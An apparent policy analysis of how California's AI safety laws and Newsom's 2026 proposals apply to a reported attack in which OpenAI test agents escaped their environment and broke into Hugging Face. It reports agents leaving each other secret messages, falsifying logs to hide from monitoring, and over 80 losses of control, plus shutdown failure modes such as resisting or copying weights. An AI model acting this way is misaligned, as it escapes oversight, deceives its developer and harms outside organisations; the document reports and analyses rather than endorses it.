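SB 1047 never became law, so applying it to the attack means interpreting its text without court rulings. It also means assuming that at least one of the models exceeded the bill's compute and cost thresholds, which is very likely for OpenAI's newest models.

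### SB 1047's duties before training

SB 1047's cybersecurity duty applies poorly to the attack. It would have required OpenAI to protect its model from theft, misuse and dangerous modification, but a company could fully secure its weights against theft and still let its agents attack someone else.

SB 1047 would also have required OpenAI to be able to shut the model down promptly. OpenAI may well have had that ability already, but it would have been of little use because OpenAI didn't identify its agents as the likely source of the attack until a week after the attack ended. The bill would have helped a little more by requiring OpenAI to state in its safety protocol, before training, when it would carry out a shutdown. Anyone reading the protocol could then have asked how OpenAI expected to detect those conditions.

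The duty to take reasonable care fits the attack best. OpenAI admitted afterward that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That is good evidence of carelessness, because a prudent company would usually listen to its experts or have a reason not to. OpenAI had also reduced the models' guardrails for the test and relied on the testing environment to contain the models, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

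But SB 1047 required care only against critical harms, and access to five datasets falls far short of one. The attorney general would have had to argue that agents that could break into Hugging Face might have broken into a hospital network or a power company instead, and that OpenAI should have foreseen this. The argument is plausible, since OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test and knew that the models might be good at hacking.

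If the attorney general had proved a violation, theft would have been enough for a fine, even without a critical harm. A court might have treated the taking of private data as theft.

The release ban had an exception for "reasonable evaluation", so it probably would not have applied to OpenAI's test of its models. The attorney general could plausibly have argued that an evaluation isn't reasonable if the agents can leave it and attack another company, but the state would still have needed to show an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

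The ban would have mattered more after the attack. Before selling access to the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the attack showed that the model posed an unreasonable risk. GPT-5.6 is a harder case because its public version has its guardrails in place, so the attack is weaker evidence of the risk it poses.

### When OpenAI would have had to report under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general, with no exception for incidents during testing. The attack matches two of the bill's four kinds of incident, because the agents did something no user had requested and important technical controls failed.

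The event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. A court would probably have found that the attack did, because hundreds of agents with proven hacking skills were loose on the internet without human supervision, which is more dangerous than the same agents confined to a test. OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed an existing risk, or that a break-in at a website for AI developers doesn't make a disaster more likely. Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress at the time, but his interpretation seems right.

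If OpenAI first had good reason on 20 July to suspect its agents, the deadline would have been 23 July. By then the company had already announced the attack, so the attorney general would have learned nothing from the report that the public didn't already know.

SB 1047 might have made more difference to earlier incidents, because reports of them could have given the attorney general several weeks to ask questions before the attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Reuters later linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June.

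That depends on when OpenAI knew what had happened. CNA reports that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. A 72-hour deadline doesn't help with an incident the developer hasn't noticed.

### SB 53's four kinds of incident

SB 53 was in force in July 2026, and requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

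| Kind of incident | What matches | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, or their theft or modification, causing death or injury | Nothing reported | Both the access and the injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control | Death or injury |
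| A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Agents falsified some of their activity logs | Possibly a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The first three clearly do not apply to a break-in that injured nobody. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* pointed out this gap before Newsom signed the law.

The fourth kind is a much closer match. Mission Local reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own logs. If they faked the logs to hide their actions from OpenAI, they were deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring.

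The attack took place during an evaluation, but that alone does not exempt it from SB 53. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Mission Local makes the exception sound broader by describing the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and such a test is not obviously designed to make a model falsify its developer's records. OpenAI could argue that any hacking test encourages a model to get round controls, but this would stretch the exception a long way.

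The harder requirement is that the deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. It arguably did, because several hundred agents that hide their activities while attacking a company could do enormous damage if they chose a different target. But these agents had a narrow goal and caused damage far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The text supports either answer, though the case for reporting is stronger than most press coverage suggests.

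If the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered the relevant facts on 20 July, the 15-day deadline was 4 August. If it learned about the falsified logs only later, the deadline would also be later. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, so the latest possible deadline was 10 September. The 24-hour deadline would have applied only if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

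On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly's privacy committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's technical report and METR's findings on the agents' behaviour came out 16 days later. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the attack did not count as the fourth kind of incident.

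It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because SB 53 keeps individual reports out of public records. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Besides the reporting rule, SB 53's requirement that OpenAI follow its own framework might apply. The framework has to cover incident response and risks from internal use, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The state could seek a fine if OpenAI promised in the framework to monitor agents under test and then did not. SB 53 did not otherwise require OpenAI to monitor them.

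OpenAI itself has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, concludes that California must ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. One of its co-authors is Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group.

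### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said AI developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, including during testing.

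On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CNA, this was the first suit by any state over the cyberattacks. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state may name later. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta makes two claims, described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the allegation that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs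 that agents had escaped.

The other claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the tests' social value. This looks like the harder claim, because Hugging Face is a single private company. Bonta seems to be trying to show a wider danger by citing other incidents and possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks.

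He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could exploit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings support the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable, but they don't establish that the company knew this testing environment was unsafe.

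The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. Bonta's office described the losses of control as "at least 80 cyber incidents" in a statement quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). That wording may exaggerate, because losing control of an agent need not involve an attack on anyone. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

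Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. The Vanguard, citing CyberScoop, reports that in the complaint he describes the company's answers to his subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed his office several times. According to Myrow, it also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, an independent report it commissioned, and its stronger safeguards, in statements quoted by The Vanguard and in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have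 reported break-ins by their own models. Those incidents might persuade a judge that agents are difficult to contain, but OpenAI could still have been careless, even if its competitors were too.

The state wants court orders to stop the alleged violations and remove the nuisance, which could force OpenAI to improve its monitoring and secure its testing environments. It also seeks the return of improperly obtained money and any profits from the alleged misconduct, plus civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately, but the orders probably matter more to both sides than the penalties.

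None of the detailed press accounts of the complaint mentions SB 53. IBTimes UK, Xinhua and the Associated Press mention only the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. It is unconfirmed whether Bonta uses SB 53 this way.

He has good reasons to rely on older laws. SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention injunctions, and his state's emergency office had said the attack was not reportable. Under SB 1047, he could have asked for an injunction based on a specific duty of care in developing AI models. Now he has to persuade a court that general laws on business practices and nuisance require much the same care.

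Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because the state can demand evidence from OpenAI before trial. If the parties settle first, much of that evidence could stay private.

### Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack

"It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," Wiener told Mission Local. He is right about one argument, because eight Democrats in Congress had called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in their August 2024 letter to Newsom, and by 2026 AI agents were breaking into companies on their own. But nobody died, and the damage fell far short of the bill's definition of a critical harm. Two of the eight, Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still wanted federal regulation instead.

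The attack also bears on Newsom's objection that SB 1047 would miss dangerous smaller models. The danger in this case came from one of the leading developers' most capable models, the kind SB 1047 targeted. One case can't show that small models are safe, but it supports regulating large ones first.

It is much less certain that the bill would have stopped the attack. OpenAI's researchers already thought better monitoring was important, but the company did not implement it. A legal duty of care would have helped them argue for it internally, but OpenAI might still have decided that its testing environment was good enough. The bill's limits on fines would also have weakened the deterrent.

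Anthropic's experience is another reason for doubt, because it shows that a company can accept a duty of care, and mostly mean it, but still be unable to contain its agents. Anthropic had its own safety policy and had cautiously backed SB 1047. Its models still got out of their testing environments and broke into three outside organisations, according to Engadget.

Nathan Calvin, who had worked for the bill and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start developing mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent losses of control. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That estimate is a guess, but Calvin's point about audits is sound. After the attack, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. They agreed to look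 only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. SB 1047's auditors would have seen unredacted documents and assessed the company's internal controls.

Even so, the first audit might have come too late, because OpenAI could have scheduled it for the autumn. In a spring audit, a competent auditor might have asked how OpenAI would know if an agent left its testing environment. OpenAI would then have had a few months to fix the problem, and would have had to explain the published audit report if it didn't.

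## California's 2026 proposals for independent verification and emergency shutdown

In his last months as governor, Newsom asked for several of the rules he had vetoed in 2024. He signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, then ordered state agencies to study outside audits and a "kill switch" for frontier models. In November he published their recommendations. Only the two bills are law, and neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

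### The two laws on auditors

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a way for California to recognise independent verification organizations, private bodies with the technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether models comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

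Tamarack, the fictional company from earlier sections, could hire a recognised verifier to reassure the hospitals that buy its model, but it could also release the model without one. For now, the laws matter mainly as preparation. A shortage of competent auditors was one difficulty with the audit clause that legislators dropped from SB 53. If a later law makes verification compulsory, California will at least have a procedure for choosing verifiers.

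That procedure does not exist yet. The Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of audit rules, has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to carry out a second set of duties, probably those for the auditor registry.

### Newsom's order and his change of position

Newsom set those deadlines on 18 September in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. He also gave the agency until 16 November to report on whether certain changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work. It had to consider at least four:

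1. Large frontier developers would have verifiers on site to carry out periodic audits and evaluations.
2. Verifiers would check the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already produce.
3. Frontier models would have a kill switch, and a verifier would keep checking that it worked.
4. Developers would have to report a range of incidents in which they lost control of a model.

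The order instructed state agencies and put no duties on developers. But SB 1047 had already included outside audits, a shutdown duty and reports of incidents that had hurt nobody. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the order a "change of tune" and attributes it to growing public alarm. The attack on Hugging Face and similar break-ins had come to light over the summer, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that AI could "kill all humans". Newsom also cites apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons in the order.

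Newsom could reasonably answer that he had asked for evidence in 2024 and now had more of it. That would explain his new interest in audits and shutdown, but it doesn't address his main objection to SB 1047, which was that it covered only the largest models. In his order, he asks about rules for "large frontier developers", so it has the same limitation. In the preamble, he describes the expert group he convened in 2024 and his signing of SB 53, but he doesn't mention the veto or explain the change.

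The politics had changed too. Newsom is a likely presidential candidate for 2028, and he told reporters in Washington that public anxiety about AI was at "12 out of 10", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Supporting the proposals also carries less risk for him than signing SB 1047 would have, because his term ends in January and his successor will probably have to sign or veto any resulting bill.

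### Standards set by the state

Newsom named four outside experts to advise the agency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute. Newsom presented the resulting 85-page document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November and offered it as a template for federal law.

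The agency went further than Newsom's four questions. In his order, Newsom had envisioned verifiers deciding which standards were adequate, but the agency recommended that the state set minimum standards itself. It also recommended that officials have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency and to limit the use of AI in developing more AI.

State standards would address SB 53's main weakness, which is that developers write the rules by which the state judges them. If the state required four weeks of outside testing for biological risks, Tamarack could no longer comply by promising two days in its framework and keeping that promise. The new proposal is stronger on this point than SB 1047, which would have left the protocol to the developer.

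The plan also revives Anthropic's objection from 2024 that safety practices were changing too quickly for the state to prescribe them. A required test could still become obsolete. The agency would have the standards refer to national and international ones, which may make them easier to keep current. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the agency approvingly cites the work of Guidelight AI Standards, a group that has drafted such standards.

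The accounts differ on who would have to meet the standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "all AI companies". Wiblin describes minimum standards for large frontier developers only, as does UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency. The narrower version is probably right, since Newsom's order had asked about on-site verifiers for large frontier developers. If the standards applied to every AI company, they would cover the start-ups that SB 1047 was meant to exclude.

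The agency would also change SB 53's definition of a large developer, which depends on revenue. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, agrees with the agency that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to qualify, whatever the company's revenue. This would cover companies that spend heavily but earn little, as SB 1047 would have.

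### Verifiers inside the companies

Under the November plan, licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess each large developer continuously. According to Wiblin, they would have full access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their findings unredacted. SB 1047 would have required one audit a year and given the attorney general the full report only on request, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

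Continuous access would largely fix a timing problem in SB 1047, under which the attorney general might not have learned of alarming test results until after a release. If Tamarack's testers got past the filter on a new model, an on-site verifier could learn of it the same week and tell the state before the model was released.

The burden of proving compliance would also fall on the company, not the verifier. If the company could not prove it was complying, Wiblin reports, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did. He points out that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. But a company can welcome evaluators and still dislike a rule that lets a judge stop its work when it can't satisfy them.

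A verifier that depends on a developer for its income may hesitate to give that developer bad news. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works at the testing non-profit METR, telling a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. To address this, the agency would license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to verifiers, so that developers would not choose their own.

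The second idea is likely to be more effective, because a verifier can keep its licence and still be too lenient with the client that hired it. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research institute LawAI, praises the agency's plan for its treatment of verification but notes that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them.

According to CalMatters, the agency would fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster for academics and start-ups, with a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. This could work against the other proposals, because it would make auditing more expensive and give developers a reason to buy no more of it than the law requires.

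### Shutdown plans and emergency orders

Each large developer would need a tested plan for shutting down its models, and a verifier would check the plan. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, and its yearly audit would have covered that duty. The agency's version is somewhat stronger because it specifically calls for testing the shutdown plan and for continuous outside checks.

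The 2026 proposal would let state officials order a shutdown themselves, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an injunction. According to UA.News, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident and update its safety guidance.

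Wiblin adds that the power would apply only if the company was not already acting. Suppose Tamarack's agents escape from a test and start breaking into hospital networks. If Tamarack switches them off itself, the state has no reason to intervene. If it hesitates because the same model serves thousands of paying customers, officials could order it to stop the agents. Under the least-restrictive rule, the customers might keep their service.

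It is less certain that a shutdown would always work. Developers would have to test the ways it could fail, which according to Wiblin include a model that resists, a model that copies its weights to another computer, and outsiders who gain access to the shutdown controls. Even a perfect switch can't shut down copies of the model run from weights that the company has published or a thief has taken. Somebody also has to notice the problem in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

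### Faster reports and wider protection for whistleblowers

Developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. This would remove most of the doubt SB 53's definition left about whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face is reportable. The deadline for reporting most incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, a day less than SB 1047 allowed.

The rule could also produce many reports. California's complaint against OpenAI already counts more than 80 losses of control at that company alone, and if the law doesn't define the term, it could include an agent opening the wrong folder. For this reason, Newsom's 2025 working group advised starting with a narrow list of incidents. A 48-hour deadline could also distract the people dealing with an emergency, as Anthropic said of SB 1047's deadline. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address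 much of that objection.

According to CalMatters, the agency also wants to extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered but SB 53 does not.

### Limits on using AI to develop AI

The most novel recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. The fear is that each generation would arrive faster than the last, leaving people little time to test or understand it.

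Developers would report quarterly how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. For example, if Tamarack's agents used 40% of its computing power to design and test new models, officials might limit them to 20%, and the company would have to slow down or give more of the work to its human researchers.

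SB 1047 had no similar provision. It would have made Tamarack assess a new model before using it for most in-house work, but a model that passed could then have worked on its successor without limit. Under the new proposal, the state could set a cap but would not have to, so Bullock overstated it in joking that the agency was "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT".

The cap has a practical advantage, because companies can count computing power. But the law would have to define AI research so that companies could not escape the cap by relabelling their research, as Wiblin warns. For example, if an agent improves the software that schedules jobs in Tamarack's data centre, new models will train faster, but the company could call the work maintenance.

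Officials would also need a way to decide when the risk had become unacceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control do not yet exist. The institute was commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, but California would need the same measures. Without them, officials could know exactly how much computing Tamarack's agents use but would have to guess whether that amount is dangerous.

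### The proposals compared with SB 1047

Most of the recommendations restore a duty from SB 1047 in a stronger form. A few of the old duties have no announced replacement:

| Subject | SB 1047 | November 2026 recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes its own protocol, which must amount to reasonable care | State sets minimum standards | Stronger |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Continuous assessment by licensed verifiers | Stronger |
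| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry it out, subject to the yearly audit | Developer must have a tested plan, which a verifier checks | Stronger |
| Emergency action by the state | Attorney general asks a court for an injunction | Officials order a shutdown, and a court reviews it afterwards | Stronger |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including some incidents that hurt nobody | 48 hours for most, including any loss of control | Stronger |
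| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Adds contractors and former employees to SB 53 | Mostly restored |
| AI systems doing AI research | Safety assessment before most in-house use | Quarterly reports on computing, and a possible cap | New |
| General duty of reasonable care | Required | None announced | Still missing |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Required | None announced | Still missing |
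| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing | Required of cluster operators | None announced | Still missing |

State standards could partly replace the missing duties. A standard might, for instance, bar developers from releasing a model whose safeguards fail a certain test. That would be clearer than a ban on "unreasonable risk", but it would cover only the dangers that officials had anticipated. SB 1047's ban would have applied even if Tamarack had discovered a new kind of danger.

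### Whether a release would have to wait

California has not settled whether a developer would need anyone's consent before releasing a model. The Governor of California describes independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Legislators could bar Tamarack from launching until a verifier signs off, much like the auditor's certificate that SB 1047 briefly included in June 2024. They could also let Tamarack launch before the verifier finishes.

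The second reading is more likely. CalMatters lists the main recommendations without mentioning a sign-off before release, although its headline refers to halting dangerous releases. Wiblin doesn't mention one either, and he probably would have if the plan included it, since he wants strict rules and goes through the plan's strengths one by one.

Under the plan, a court could forbid a company from continuing development until it proved that it was complying, and officials could halt a model in an emergency. Both powers apply only after something has gone wrong. A developer that met the standards would apparently not need the state's permission, so this would still not be a licensing system. However, the state would know far more about an unreleased model than it would have under SB 1047, and could act sooner.

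### The proposed ballot initiative

A separate proposal, initiative 25-0034A1, came closer to an approval step. An initiative lets Californians vote directly on a law if enough of them sign a petition. The state published an official summary of this one on 4 February 2026. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes a new California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. Developers of advanced AI would have to send the commission a safety plan and notify it before expanding their systems' capabilities.

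The initiative also provides for annual certification and lets the commission delay an expansion. Under such a law, Tamarack might have to notify the commission before letting its model act on its own on customers' computers, and the commission could make it wait. This falls short of a licensing requirement, because Tamarack could presumably go ahead if the commission did nothing. But officials could delay a product without first persuading a judge, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 allowed.

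The initiative covers far more than catastrophes, including lost jobs, threats to democracy and the concentration of power as well as safety and loss of human control. A seven-member commission would have struggled to assess a new model on all of these issues, and companies would have found its decisions hard to predict.

It is unconfirmed whether the initiative's backers collected enough signatures to qualify it for the ballot. The official and press accounts of the November report describe the state's existing AI laws but don't mention a safety commission, so the initiative almost certainly did not become law that month.

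### Support and doubts

The governor's office published favourable reactions the day after Newsom released the plan. AVERI welcomed the combination of state standards and independent checks, and urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, praised the emergency orders and the state's proposed power to require corrective action. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI thought Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the recommendations became law.

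A governor's press office has no reason to collect criticism, so the page is poor evidence of how widely people supported the plan. Organisations that work on auditing also stand to gain influence, and perhaps income, from a law that requires audits. Bullock's comments are more useful because he identifies what the agency left undecided, including details of incident reporting that will depend on a bill's wording.

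Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's 2025 working group and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see progress on issues such as independent evaluation. In that statement, he did not endorse a state shutdown order or a cap on AI research, the two proposals that would constrain Anthropic most. OpenAI had already asked California to require developers to monitor models during testing, a much smaller request.

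Wiblin supports the plan but acknowledges that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth, and that the state would have to pay for new staff of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticizes OpenAI's federal blueprint for relying on test methods and a supply of certified assessors that will take years to develop. SB 813 gives California a head start, but if a new law required verification before competent verifiers were available, the state would have to delay the requirement or accept poor audits.

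The plan also leaves out harms that most people are more likely to face than a catastrophe. CalMatters notes that it does not cover automated discrimination, job losses or children's mental health. The report's co-authors respond that a system of trained auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to test models for other harms later.

### The likely legal objections

Wiblin expects any lawsuits against the new rules to rely on free speech, the limits of California's territory, and due process. A developer might argue, for example, that requiring it to report on its research is compelled speech, or that an order to switch off a chatbot suppresses what the chatbot would have told its users. The second argument seems weaker if officials are responding to a cyberattack rather than to what the chatbot wrote.

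The territorial objection could be harder to answer. Suppose Tamarack runs its model in Texas for customers in Ohio. Its lawyers would challenge California's right to shut that model down. The state could limit its order to Tamarack's California offices and customers, but an agent running in Texas would continue attacking a power company. Wiblin thinks the rules could reach companies that do business in California, within limits, and those limits would matter most in an emergency.

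Due process requires the government to treat people fairly before it takes away their property or freedom. A developer could complain that the state had shut down its product before a judge heard its side. The agency seems to have anticipated this with quick access to a court, the rule about the least restrictive measure, and the duty to lift an order once the danger has passed. Officials in other fields can act first and justify themselves later, as when a health inspector closes a restaurant. But mistakenly shutting down a widely used model could interrupt thousands of businesses rather than one, so a court might well demand stronger evidence.

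Congress could also override California's rules, though Wiblin thinks this is less likely than a court challenge. He has heard that a federal ban on state AI laws has almost no chance of passing in the weeks before the new Congress begins, and he expects voters' hostility to AI to make a ban difficult to pass after that.

### Becerra and the next legislature

Xavier Becerra, who won the November election for governor, takes office in January. He called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," he said in the statement the Governor of California published.

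Wiblin noticed that Becerra's list omits the cap on AI research, the part of the plan Wiblin cares about most. One statement doesn't prove that Becerra opposes the cap. But it is the newest idea in the plan and would most directly slow a company down, so it would be an obvious concession in negotiations.

The Speaker of the Assembly has said that AI safety will be a top priority, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers. Wiener will no longer be in the legislature, because voters have elected him to Pelosi's old seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

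Legislators also have to decide how soon a law should apply. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin considers that far too late because he thinks AI systems could be doing nearly all the work of developing their successors by summer 2027. His forecast is uncertain, but even if he is wrong, developers could release several more generations of models before 2028.

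Two kinds of bill would take effect sooner. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats hold enough seats, but a few reluctant members could demand weaker rules in return for their votes. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If a special session finished in March, the law would apply from around the end of June.

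Newsom had raised the idea of a special session in September, before he had the recommendations. Wiblin now expects the decision to fall to Becerra. As of early December, the recommendations were not yet in a bill, and 7 December is the first day the new legislature can introduce one.
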